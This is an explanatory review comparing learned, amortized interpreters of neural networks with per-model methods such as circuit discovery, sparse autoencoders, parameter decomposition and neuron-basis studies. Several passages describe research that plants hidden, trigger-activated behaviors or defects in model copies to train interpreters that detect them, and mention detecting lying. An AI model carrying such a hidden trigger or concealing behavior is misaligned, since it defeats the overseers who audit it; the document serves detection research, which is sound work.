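# Amortized versus Per-Model Analysis in Scaling Interpretability to Frontier AI Systems

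## What does it mean to amortize the analysis of a neural network?

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behavior by what happens inside it. In *per-model analysis*, researchers run a new search or fit for each network they want to explain, called the *target model*. Circuit discovery, the search for the few components and connections that produce a given behavior, works this way. Alternatively, researchers can train a second model, a *learned interpreter*, to map a target model's internals to an explanation, and then reuse it. Training the interpreter takes a lot of computation, but each later explanation takes little, so the initial computation is spread over many uses. Statisticians call this strategy *amortized inference* and have about a decade of experience with how it succeeds and fails.

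A neural network does arithmetic in a sequence of layers. Training sets the *weights*, the numbers used in that arithmetic, and a large language model has billions of them. When the network runs on a text, its weights stay fixed, and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an *activation*, at each token (a word or piece of a word). The activations depend on the input. A *feature* is a property of the input that the activations encode, such as being written in French. *Fine-tuning* trains a finished network further on a smaller dataset, which changes its weights.

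### Solving each case, or learning the solution once

Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, introduce the statistics with a thrown ball. Someone throws with a fixed force at an unknown angle θ, a tailwind of varying strength pushes the ball, and an observer measures the distance x at which it lands. Bayesian inference works back from the distance to the angle. It needs a *prior* p(θ), which states how plausible each angle was before the throw, and a *likelihood* p(x|θ), which states how probable the measured distance is at each angle. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two to give the *posterior*, the plausibility of each angle after the measurement:

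$$p(\theta \mid x) \propto p(x \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that only 20, 45 and 70 degrees are possible, with prior probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the ball lands at 13 metres. A 45-degree throw usually goes further than that, so let the likelihoods be 0.3, 0.05 and 0.3. The products are 0.075, 0.025 and 0.075, and dividing by their sum gives posterior probabilities of about 0.43, 0.14 and 0.43. The 45-degree angle was the most probable before the measurement and is now the least probable. A single best guess would hide this change and the fact that the measurement cannot distinguish the other two angles.

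With realistic models nobody can do this sum by hand. The standard tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which wanders through candidate values of θ and visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. It needs many evaluations of the likelihood, and a new observation calls for a new run. That is tolerable for one ball. It is much less so for NASA's Orbiting Carbon Observatory-2, a satellite that takes about a million measurements of light spectra a day, each of which needs its own estimate of carbon dioxide. Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser (2024), in *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*, use the satellite to motivate the other strategy, and they give a toy problem that shows the difference well. For any number X, find the δ that minimizes

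$$g(X,\delta) = \log\{(3-X)^2 + 100(\delta - X^2)^2 + 1\}$$

One can search for the best δ at X = 1.5 and repeat the search for each new X. But the best δ is always X², so anyone who knows this rule can calculate δ without searching. In most real problems nobody can write the rule down, so amortized inference trains a neural network to approximate it. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues estimate that, after training, parameter estimation is typically at least a hundred times faster.

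The training data come from a simulator, which is why the field goes by the name *simulation-based inference*. The simulator need not supply a formula for the likelihood. It only has to run forwards, from an angle to a distance. In *neural posterior estimation*, the most direct version, the user draws an angle from the prior, simulates a throw, stores the pair, and repeats (1,000 times in the ball example). A network $q_\phi(\theta \mid x)$ with adjustable weights φ then takes in a distance and puts out a whole distribution over angles. Training minimizes

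$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(\theta,x)\sim p(\theta,x)}\left[-\log q_\phi(\theta \mid x)\right]$$

so the network loses points whenever it gives low probability to the angle that actually produced the distance. No true posterior appears anywhere in this formula, yet the posterior is what the network learns. To see why, group the pairs by x. The loss then splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta \mid x)\,\|\,q_\phi(\theta \mid x)\big)\right] + \text{constant}$$

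The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero only when they agree. The constant does not depend on φ, so minimizing the loss drives $q_\phi$ to the posterior, provided the network is flexible enough and there are enough pairs. Papamakarios and Murray (2016) proved the corresponding proposition in *Fast ε-free Inference of Simulation Models with Bayesian Conditional Density Estimation*.

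Papamakarios and Murray called learning the posterior for every possible x "grossly inefficient" for someone who cares about only one. On a small test problem, their all-purpose network took 10,000 simulations. A version that steered its simulations towards the one observed value took 1,800, but was accurate only near that value. Amortized inference also has a weaker guarantee. Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) point out in *BayesFlow 2* that a converged MCMC run returns the posterior of the assumed model even when that model describes reality poorly, whereas a trained network's output can stop matching any coherent posterior when real data no longer resemble the simulations (misspecification).

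### Translating the parts

For a learned interpreter, x is what the researcher can record from the network, θ is the explanation, the prior is the set of training cases, and the simulator is the process that generates cases with known explanations. The details of each depend on whether the interpreter takes activations or weights as input.

| Role | Thrown ball | Interpreter of activations | Interpreter of weights |
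|---|---|---|---|
| Data x | Landing distance | Activation vectors | Weights, or a change in weights |
| Unknown θ | Throwing angle | What the activation encodes | What the network has learned to do |
| Prior | Plausible angles | Texts (and networks) in the training set | Networks in the training set |
| Simulator | Physics program | The target model, run on text with known properties | A procedure that trains networks to have chosen properties |

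The last row matters most in practice. A researcher can produce another training pair for an interpreter of activations by running the target model on one more text, but has to train or fine-tune another network to produce one for an interpreter of weights.

Diff Interpretation Tuning, introduced in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025), is probably the closest match to neural posterior estimation. It trains an interpreter to describe what fine-tuning has done to a language model. Goel and colleagues first chose the answer the interpreter should give, such as "Harry Potter". They then had an off-the-shelf model write conversations in the persona of a Harry Potter fan, and fine-tuned a copy of the base model on those conversations. The copy brings up its topic only when a secret trigger phrase opens the prompt. They made 4,760 copies,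 each with its own topic, trained the interpreter on 4,660 and kept 100 for testing. In the terms above, they drew θ (the topic) from a prior and ran a simulator (writing the conversations and fine-tuning on them) to get x.

Their loss fits too. It is the usual language-model loss, $-\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$, where q is a question such as "What topic have you been trained on?" and $y_t$ is the t-th token of the correct answer. The token log-probabilities sum to the log-probability of the whole answer, so this is $-\log q_\phi(\theta \mid x)$ with the answer text as θ. The weights x enter in an unusual way, because the interpreter is a small add-on that researchers attach to the fine-tuned copy, which then describes itself. The question q also has a counterpart in statistics. Kühmichel and colleagues give their networks an extra "context" input, which can specify, for example, the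 prior to assume. An interpreter that can take many different questions is amortized over questions in the same sense.

An amortized interpreter's answers depend heavily on its prior. When Goel and colleagues trained one interpreter on hidden topics and another on copies fine-tuned on news stories, each was essentially useless on the other's task. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose language model from Anthropic, every weight of some small image classifiers as plain text, with no tools and no way to run the networks. Nobody had trained Claude for this task, so its prior was whatever its general training had taught it about public datasets. It correctly named CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs of vehicles and animals, for networks trained on CIFAR-10. But it also named CIFAR-10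 for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food and, at 45% confidence, for a network whose weights Ahmed had scrambled.

In the most informative test, Ahmed moved the vehicle classes to different outputs of the network. Claude still found which outputs belonged together, but it named them in CIFAR-10's standard order, which was now wrong for every class pair it interpreted. It had inferred the grouping from the weights and taken the names from its prior knowledge of CIFAR-10. These experiments were mostly single runs with one model, so the percentages are not very reliable, but the relabelling test clearly separates the two sources.

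### Over inputs, over activations, over models

An interpreter can be called "amortized" at three levels, which differ in what it can be used on without retraining. A claim about one level implies little about the next.

The narrowest level is reuse across the inputs of one model. A common way to explain a single prediction is to score how much each part of the input contributed. Shapley values, a scoring rule from game theory, do this by running the model on many versions of the input with parts removed, which is slow. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a model that predicts the Shapley values directly from the text, after training on as few as 5,000 examples scored by the slow method. *Learn to Rank* (2026) does something similar for image classifiers. Both need new training for every target model. This level is the most straightforward because the slow method defines the right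 answer and can supply as many labels as the available compute allows.

The next level of reuse is across the activations of one model. The interpreter takes in an activation from any input and reports what it encodes, often in free text. Examples include activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation, and natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in text that a second model uses to reconstruct it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, use an encoder that compresses the activations into a short list of active concepts and a decoder that answers questions about the model's behavior from that list alone. An interpreter at this level can handle questions its builders never scored, but *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) notes that earlier trained systems mostly explain only the model they came from.

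The widest level is reuse across many models. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* shares one decoder among several networks. *Meta-Models* (2024) tried this earlier by fine-tuning an interpreter on tasks such as detecting emotions and languages. The interpreter also recognized lying, which was not among those tasks, and worked across model families. Interpreters of weights belong at this level almost by definition, because each network is a single data point for them. The range of networks can still be narrow. Goel and colleagues cover fine-tuned copies of one base model. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained on about 4,400 separately generated transformers (the architecture behind language models) with planted, known defects, but each had only about 2,000 weights.

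General-purpose language models are hard to place in this scheme. Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, count in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from its prompt, as a form of amortization, since the model reuses what it learned from other tasks. By that standard, a chatbot that reads weights is an amortized interpreter, though nobody built it to be one. But the way it works can look like per-model analysis. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write and run its own analysis programs on small networks. Astra reused its analytical skill but started a new analysis for each network. On tasks that required reading off a property, it passed all 40 instances whose answer followed from the weights alone, and 65 of 126 whose answer depended on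 how the network behaves on real data that Astra did not receive.

### A precedent for reuse over models

Statisticians met the widest level before interpretability researchers did. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning*, called it "doubly-amortized" inference. They work with variational inference, which picks, from a family of manageable distributions, the one closest to the posterior. Write $F_i(x,q)$ for the quality of the approximation q when model i has produced the observation x:

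$$F_i(x,q) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\left[\log \frac{p_i(x,\theta)}{q(\theta)}\right]$$

Higher is better, and the best possible q is the posterior itself. The three ways of working differ only in where the maximization stands:

$$\mathbb{E}_i\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_q F_i(x,q)\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\max_\phi \mathbb{E}_x F_i\big(x,f_\phi(x)\big)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_\phi \mathbb{E}_i\,\mathbb{E}_x F_i\big(x,g_\phi(D_i,x)\big)$$

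The left-hand term is the best quality attainable by optimizing separately for every observation. The middle term uses one function trained for each model and reused across that model's observations, and the right-hand term uses a single function for all the models. Each step moves the maximum outside one more average, so it cannot raise the best attainable quality, provided the shared function is no more flexible on any one model than a function fitted to that model. The quality lost at each step is the amortization gap.

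The shared function g has an extra input, $D_i$, a sample of typical data from model i. This sample identifies the model, which is necessary because the same x can call for different answers under different models. The same problem arises for interpreters that serve several networks, because two networks may encode the same concept in quite different ways.

Wu and colleagues tried this on boxes sliding down ramps, where the task is to infer the friction from the time of descent. Each simulator had a ramp of its own length and angle. They trained on 25 of 304 simulators, with lengths up to 10 and angles between 20 and 60 degrees, and tested on angles from 5 to 85 degrees. The squared error stayed below 0.001 for lengths up to 20 and angles up to 70 degrees. A function trained on a single ramp did much worse. Training on more models also helped. On a task of sorting points into two clusters,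 the error fell from 21.2% with 10 training models to 15.8% with 20 and 9.9% with 50, compared with 27.9% for an ordinary single-model version. The inequality above concerns perfect optimization, so it does not rule out that sharing can reduce error when data is limited.

They also said the method was "not intended to be universal", only to cover a family of models with similar structure. It assumes that all the models have the same kinds of variables, but activations in different networks have different lengths. iter.ca's *Quick thoughts on meta-models for interpreting model weights* observes that a standard activation oracle accepts only activations of its own width. The method also assumes that the same question makes sense for every model, which seems fine for "is this model lying?" but doubtful for questions about particular components. Statisticians have meanwhile become more ambitious,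 and *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) reports a recent trend towards reusing pretrained inference networks over a wide range of tasks.

### Where the translation is loose

An explanation of a network has no agreed form, unlike an angle, which is a number with a unit. The works above use scores, lists of concepts, and sentences, and iter.ca suggests flow charts. Goel and colleagues deal with this by defining understanding as the ability to answer questions correctly, which makes it measurable but leaves open which questions to ask. When the explanation is free text, the training loss gives credit for the exact wording of the reference answer, so the interpreter learns a distribution over strings and has to divide probability among strings that mean the same thing.

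The right answer is also rarely known. Goel and colleagues call this the "ground-truth problem", and they fine-tune their own models because labelled ones are hard to find. But each label records only what the experimenter put in, and the network may have learned other things during training. The training can also partly fail, as it did with their models, which often did not reveal the hidden topic even when the prompt contained the trigger. In the ball example, by contrast, the recorded angle is exactly the one the simulator used.

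The choice of prior is also a problem. Deistler and colleagues advise care, because a prior that is too narrow excludes the real data and one that is too broad wastes simulations on irrelevant cases. A prior over throwing angles could be based on a histogram of past throws, but nobody has a comparable record for neural networks. Kabra and colleagues had to decide which defects to plant, and someone who wanted an interpreter for the most capable models would have only a handful of real examples to imitate. An interpreter's 90% confidence therefore holds relative to the collection of networks chosen for its training, and may mean little for a network from elsewhere. This seems the most serious of the three problems, because better labels or a better output format would not remove it.

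When x is a network's weights, one difficulty is that many values of x describe the same network. *WeightBench* (2026) lists such symmetries among the basic topics of the field. For instance, reordering a layer's neurons changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. Low-rank adapters (LoRA), a popular way to store a fine-tuning change, allow infinitely many descriptions of each change. They record it as a product BA of two thin matrices, and for any invertible matrix R, the pair BR and R⁻¹A gives the same product. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) converts every adapter to one standard form before passing it to the interpreter. Size is harder to get around. iter.ca calculates that even with 4,096 weights packed into each token, only 6.71% of Llama-3.1-8B's 8 billion weights would fit into the model's own 131,072-token input.

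### The case for learned interpreters

One reason to use learned interpreters despite these problems is convenience. Most hand-built techniques take human effort to set up for each kind of question, whereas the user of an activation oracle picks some tokens and types a question. Another reason is that interpreters might improve with scale, as language models did when developers gave them more data and computation. Developers can add training tasks, train for longer, and make the interpreter larger than its target. Kabra and colleagues add a safety argument for interpreters of weights. Activations show only what a model does on the inputs someone tried, and those inputs may never include the unknown trigger of a hidden behavior.

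Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Predictive Concept Decoders*, made the fullest case for this approach in a December 2025 post, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*. Steinhardt places it between the work of "pragmatic" researchers, who focus on measurable safety tasks and, in Steinhardt's view, neglect how networks build complex computations out of simple ones, and that of "ambitious" researchers, who want a complete bottom-up account, which may be impossible. Steinhardt proposes training an assistant on a lot of data for a task it can do well only by learning about the network's internals, such as predicting the effect of an intervention. The assistant must then express what it has learned in a form people can use, for example through a bottleneck of readable concepts. Steinhardt calls this approach "scalable by design" and links it to the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods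 that exploit more computation tend to beat hand-crafted ones.

The proposal addresses the ground-truth problem by using the target model's own behavior as the training label. Anyone can easily record that behavior, so nobody needs to know the correct explanation in advance. The drawback is that θ has changed. The loss now rewards good predictions, and a concept in the bottleneck can help the decoder predict without meaning what a human reader takes it to mean. To address this, Steinhardt proposes rewarding the assistant directly for how well people, or language models standing in for them, perform with its help.

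Steinhardt also expects that a large enough assistant with enough data should reach a complete understanding of its target. The theory of neural posterior estimation supports a more limited claim. In the limit, the trained function minimizes its average loss over the cases in its training set. Rare behavior, which a safety auditor most wants to find, contributes almost nothing to that average.

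## How does per-model analysis work, and what must be repeated for each new model?

Circuit discovery studies one behavior of one network. Because it does not rely on an average over training cases, the behavior can be arbitrarily rare, provided the researcher already knows of it and can write prompts that elicit it. However, the resulting circuit describes only that network.

Most of the networks in this work are transformers, which have two kinds of parts. *Attention heads* move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs) transform the information at a single token. Each part adds its output to a running sum, the *residual stream*, from which all later parts take their input. Researchers can therefore draw the network as a graph, with the parts as nodes and an edge from each part to every later part that uses its output. A circuit is a small piece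 of this graph.

### Finding a circuit by patching

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into three steps and illustrates them with GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model continues with a two-digit number above 17. To study this behavior, the researcher first collects many such prompts and picks a metric, here the probability of numbers above 17 minus the probability of the rest. Each prompt also needs a corrupted partner that lacks the property being studied. Here the partner changes the first year to 1501, so nearly any ending is valid. The researcher then decides what counts as a node, which could be a whole attention head or a single neuron. The last step, which takes the longest, is to test which nodes and which connections between them (edges)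 matter.

The basic test is *activation patching*. The researcher runs the network on the corrupted prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the clean prompt but overwrites one part's activation with the stored one. If the metric falls, the behavior depended on something that this part computes differently for the two prompts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the effect of patching a part S as

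$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

where f is the network, M the metric and $\tilde h_S$ the stored activation. Some researchers overwrite with zeros or with an average over many prompts. Conmy and colleagues prefer activations from a real prompt, since the alternatives may be values that the network never produces. Path patching applies the same test to a single edge, so that one later part receives the corrupted value while all the others receive the clean one.

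Conmy and colleagues automated the testing with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery):

1. Start from the full graph and choose a threshold τ. Order the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time and remove each provisionally, by feeding the node the corrupted value along that edge.
3. Measure how far the network's predictions now are from those of the intact network, using the KL divergence. If the removal has increased this distance by less than τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
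4. Go on to the next node. The edges left at the end are the circuit.

On the task with the years, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But the method is fragile. On two tiny transformers with a known algorithm built in, it did poorly when Conmy and colleagues patched with corrupted prompts and recovered the circuit perfectly when they patched with zeros.

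The order in which ACDC tests edges can also affect the result. Suppose two edges carry the same information and the output depends on whichever value is larger. Removing the first edge doesn't change the output, so ACDC deletes it. Removing the second would then change the output, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC tested them in the opposite order, it would keep the other edge, and you couldn't tell from either run that the network has a backup.

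### Replacing thousands of runs with a gradient

ACDC needs a separate run of the network for every edge it tests. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, approximate the effect of patching an edge E by a straight line:

$$L(E \leftarrow e_{\text{corr}}) - L \;\approx\; (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

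Here L is the metric on the clean prompt, and $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$ are the edge's values on the two prompts. One forward pass on each prompt gives these values for every edge. The gradient measures how fast L changes as an edge's value changes. A single backward pass, which developers also use to train networks, computes the gradient for all edges at once. Each pair of prompts therefore requires two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of edges.

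For a small example, let the metric depend on three edges that carry the numbers a, b and c:

$$L = 4a + b^2 + 0.1c$$

| Edge | Clean value | Corrupted value | True change in L | Gradient | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | −8 | 4 | −8 |
| b | 3 | 1 | −8 | 6 | −12 |
| c | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

On the clean prompt, L is 17.1. With a threshold of 1, both methods keep a and b and drop c. The attribution score is exact for a because the relation is linear. It is too large for b because the slope is steeper at b = 3 than it is between 3 and 1.

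Errors like the one for b are common. On a small transformer that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that attribution scores explained only about a quarter of the variation in the true patching effects (R² = 0.27) and were on average about twice as large as those effects. Yet ranking edges by these scores recovered the known circuits better than ACDC did, averaged over three tasks. Inaccurate scores can still produce a good ranking because it only needs to place the important edges above the unimportant ones.

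Attribution patching fails completely when the gradient is zero, so it cannot use ACDC's own metric, the KL divergence from the intact network. Before any patching, that divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero for every edge. Syed and colleagues recommend using attribution patching to discard most edges and ACDC to check the rest. They judged results against circuits that people had found by hand, which they call imperfect.

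A circuit can also be scored without a human answer key. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two such scores. *Faithfulness* is the share of the metric that survives when the researcher disables everything outside the circuit C:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where m(M) is the metric for the whole network and m(∅) the metric with everything disabled. *Completeness* is the same fraction for the network without the circuit, and should be near 0. In the example, patching all three edges leaves L = 1. Keeping a and b gives 17.0, so the faithfulness is 16/16.1, or 0.99, and keeping only c gives a completeness of 0.01. Such scores hold for the prompts in the test set. On other prompts the network may do the same task in another way.

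### Swapping in readable parts

A circuit of heads and MLPs shows where a computation happens but little about what that computation is, since one MLP takes part in thousands of unrelated behaviors. An obvious remedy is to analyze *neurons*, the individual units in an MLP's hidden layer. For years most researchers thought this hopeless, because many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, a property called *polysemanticity*. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this property from its best-known explanation, *superposition*. According to this explanation, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, nearly at right angles to the others. Features that rarely occur together then interfere little.

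Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to recover those directions. An SAE turns an activation x into a much longer list f of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad x \approx b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_k f_k\, d_k$$

The function g usually sets negative numbers to zero, and each $d_k$ is one learned direction. Researchers train the SAE on many of the target model's activations, with penalties for poor reconstruction and for using many features. They or a language model then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The same encoder processes every input, so even this standard per-model tool is amortized over inputs, with some loss of accuracy.

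The method assumes that activations are sums of a few fixed directions. Arora and colleagues list signs that this assumption holds imperfectly. Part of each activation is left over as an error that nobody can interpret. Features also split, so that one concept appears as several narrower ones, and absorb one another, as when a feature for a general property doesn't activate on a word that has its own feature. Barez and colleagues add that SAEs trained from different random starting points can learn different features.

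An SAE describes the state of a network at one layer. To explain how one state leads to the next, researchers use a *transcoder*, which has the same sparse form but takes in an MLP's input and predicts its output. The Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuit Tracing* introduced *attribution graphs*, which are built using a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature in this transcoder takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The researchers replace all the MLPs with the transcoder and keep the original attention heads, which gives a *replacement model* made largely of labelled features.

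An attribution graph covers one prompt. Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, together with the input tokens, the candidate outputs and the transcoder's leftover errors. The researchers fix each attention pattern, and the divisors that the network uses to rescale activations, at their values on the prompt. Between any two features the computation is then linear, and the edge from a source s to a target t has an exact value:

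$$A_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell} z_s\; v_{\text{in},t}^{\top}\, J_{\ell}\; v_{\text{out},s}^{\ell}$$

The source's strength is $z_s$, and $v_{\text{out},s}^{\ell}$ is the vector it contributes at layer ℓ. The matrix $J_\ell$ carries that contribution through the residual stream and the frozen attention to the target, and $v_{\text{in},t}$ is the direction the target responds to. The edge therefore measures how much of the target's input came directly from the source on this prompt. An ACDC edge instead measures how much worse the final answer gets when that connection carries information from a different prompt.

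Because attention is frozen, the graph cannot show why a head attended to one word instead of another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the graphs to cover this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. A more serious concern is that the replacement model might reach the right answer in a different way from the original, so researchers test graphs by intervention. With *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool, a user can set a feature to a new value and see whether the output changes as the graph implies.

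*Parameter decomposition* takes apart the weights instead of the activations. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) describes the aim as writing each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces $U_c V_c^{\top}$, each of which responds to one direction $V_c$ and adds to another direction $U_c$. The pieces must add up to the original weights, each must be as simple as possible, and each input should need only a few. On any given input, a researcher must also be able to remove the unneeded pieces in any combination without changing the output. This strict requirement gives the method a better claim than SAEs to describe the network's own mechanism. The method also takes a lot of compute, and when the paper was written, the largest language model anyone had fully decomposed had 28 million weights, excluding token embeddings.

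Their targeted version decomposes only what the network uses on chosen inputs and leaves everything else in one unexplained remainder. For code in CSS, a language for styling web pages, it needed about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 pieces instead of 9,972. In a somewhat larger model, they swapped the U directions of two pairs of pieces. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", the reverse of normal usage, while almost everything else stayed the same. This is strong evidence for the decomposition, since the training had not optimized for such a swap. Repeatability is weaker. When researchers decomposed the 28-million-weight model twice from different random starts, the best-matching directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical. The targeted runs agreed more closely,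 but their target was only two prompts.

### The 2026 case for reading neurons directly

All these tools put a learned substitute between the researcher and the network, and researchers have to train a new substitute for each network. They could skip this training if the neurons themselves were readable. Work by Arora and colleagues, including Jacob Steinhardt, reopened the question of whether they are. Steinhardt also made the case for learned interpreters.

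Arora and colleagues traced how Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like...". Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs had used the MLP's output, which mixes the neurons together. Using the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. A better gradient method closed the remaining gap with SAEs, and around 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

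They also asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, but changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer. Because they picked the 23 neurons by hand, their account is simpler than the circuit itself, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

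Goodfire, an interpretability company, went much further in October and November 2026. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that roughly 90% of neuron *poles* in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, have one main job. Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative signs of its activation. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI estimated that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

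Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and architectures, and to an early misreading of the evidence. On this view, a neuron's extra meanings usually grow out of its first one. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single job.

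In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made firmer measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to only a few of many small MLPs (the experts). When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero at each step, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%, so most of a neuron's influence comes from its rare strong activations. They also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the neuron's activations by these roles. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated.

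AI agents now do much of the describing. In the study by Tigges and colleagues, an agent runs experiments on a neuron and writes a short description of it. A second model, the judge, receives the description and has to use it:

- Told what a neuron responds to, the judge can distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.
- The judge also predicts the neuron's activation token by token. When the researchers disable the neuron and substitute these predictions where it is strongly active, they recover 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
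- From the description alone, a model can write text that activates the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

These tests are much better than asking whether a description sounds plausible, because a wrong description would fail them. The 95% result is the least impressive, since random text is easy to rule out. The second test is harder, but it covers only strong activations.

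In late November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached similar conclusions by a different route in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They look at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. When active, an MLP neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

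*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, by the same pair, uses neurons to detect harmful text and steer a model's behavior. For detection, an agent based on Claude or a simple similarity search chose neurons by their descriptions. The chosen neurons generally did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, neurons were about as good as trained methods.

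### Are neurons still too entangled?

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) supports the older view. It compared neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, in the image classifier AlexNet. Neurons captured less of what the network does and were harder for people to understand. But AlexNet dates from 2012, and part of Cammarata's argument is that older architectures produced messier neurons, so both findings could be right.

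On November 28, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) published a more direct challenge, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. They measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to hold the rise in loss within Goodfire's 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token because the largest model has so many more neurons. Goodfire had also left one always-active MLP untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept in Goodfire's test rose from 7.8% to about 18%.

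For anyone hoping to read a whole computation, the number of neurons used matters more than the share, and that number is rising, which makes the task harder. The finding is less of a problem for circuit discovery, because a single behavior may depend on a few hundred neurons even when predicting the next token well takes many thousands. It also doesn't contradict the 90% estimate, since a model could use 286,000 neurons that each have one clear function. inneratom-ai have announced a labelling study to test that.

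*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) takes an intermediate position, that networks compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, where the interference would cause too much noise. If this is right, neuron studies would avoid the problem of overlapping features, but methods applied to the residual stream, including SAEs and many learned interpreters, would still face it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the results hold for models whose architecture is secret. Goodfire reports similar results for open models with up to trillions of weights, so size alone is probably not the obstacle.

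### What carries over to the next network

| Method | Redone for each new network | Carries over | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching and ACDC | Every patching run; the interpretation of each part | Prompts, metric, code | The paired prompts differ only in the property of interest, and the network has no backups |
| Attribution patching | Three passes per prompt pair; the interpretation of each part | Prompts, metric, code | A patch's effect is roughly proportional to its size |
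| Sparse autoencoders | Training on the new activations; a label for every feature | Training recipe, labelling procedure | Activations are sums of a few fixed directions |
| Attribution graphs | Transcoders and their labels; one graph per prompt | Code, hypotheses about the steps | The replacement model works the way the original does |
| Parameter decomposition | The entire optimization | Training objective, code | Each input uses only a few simple pieces of the weights |
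| Neuron studies | A description for every neuron; circuits | The agents' procedure and tests | Strong activations account for most of a neuron's effect |

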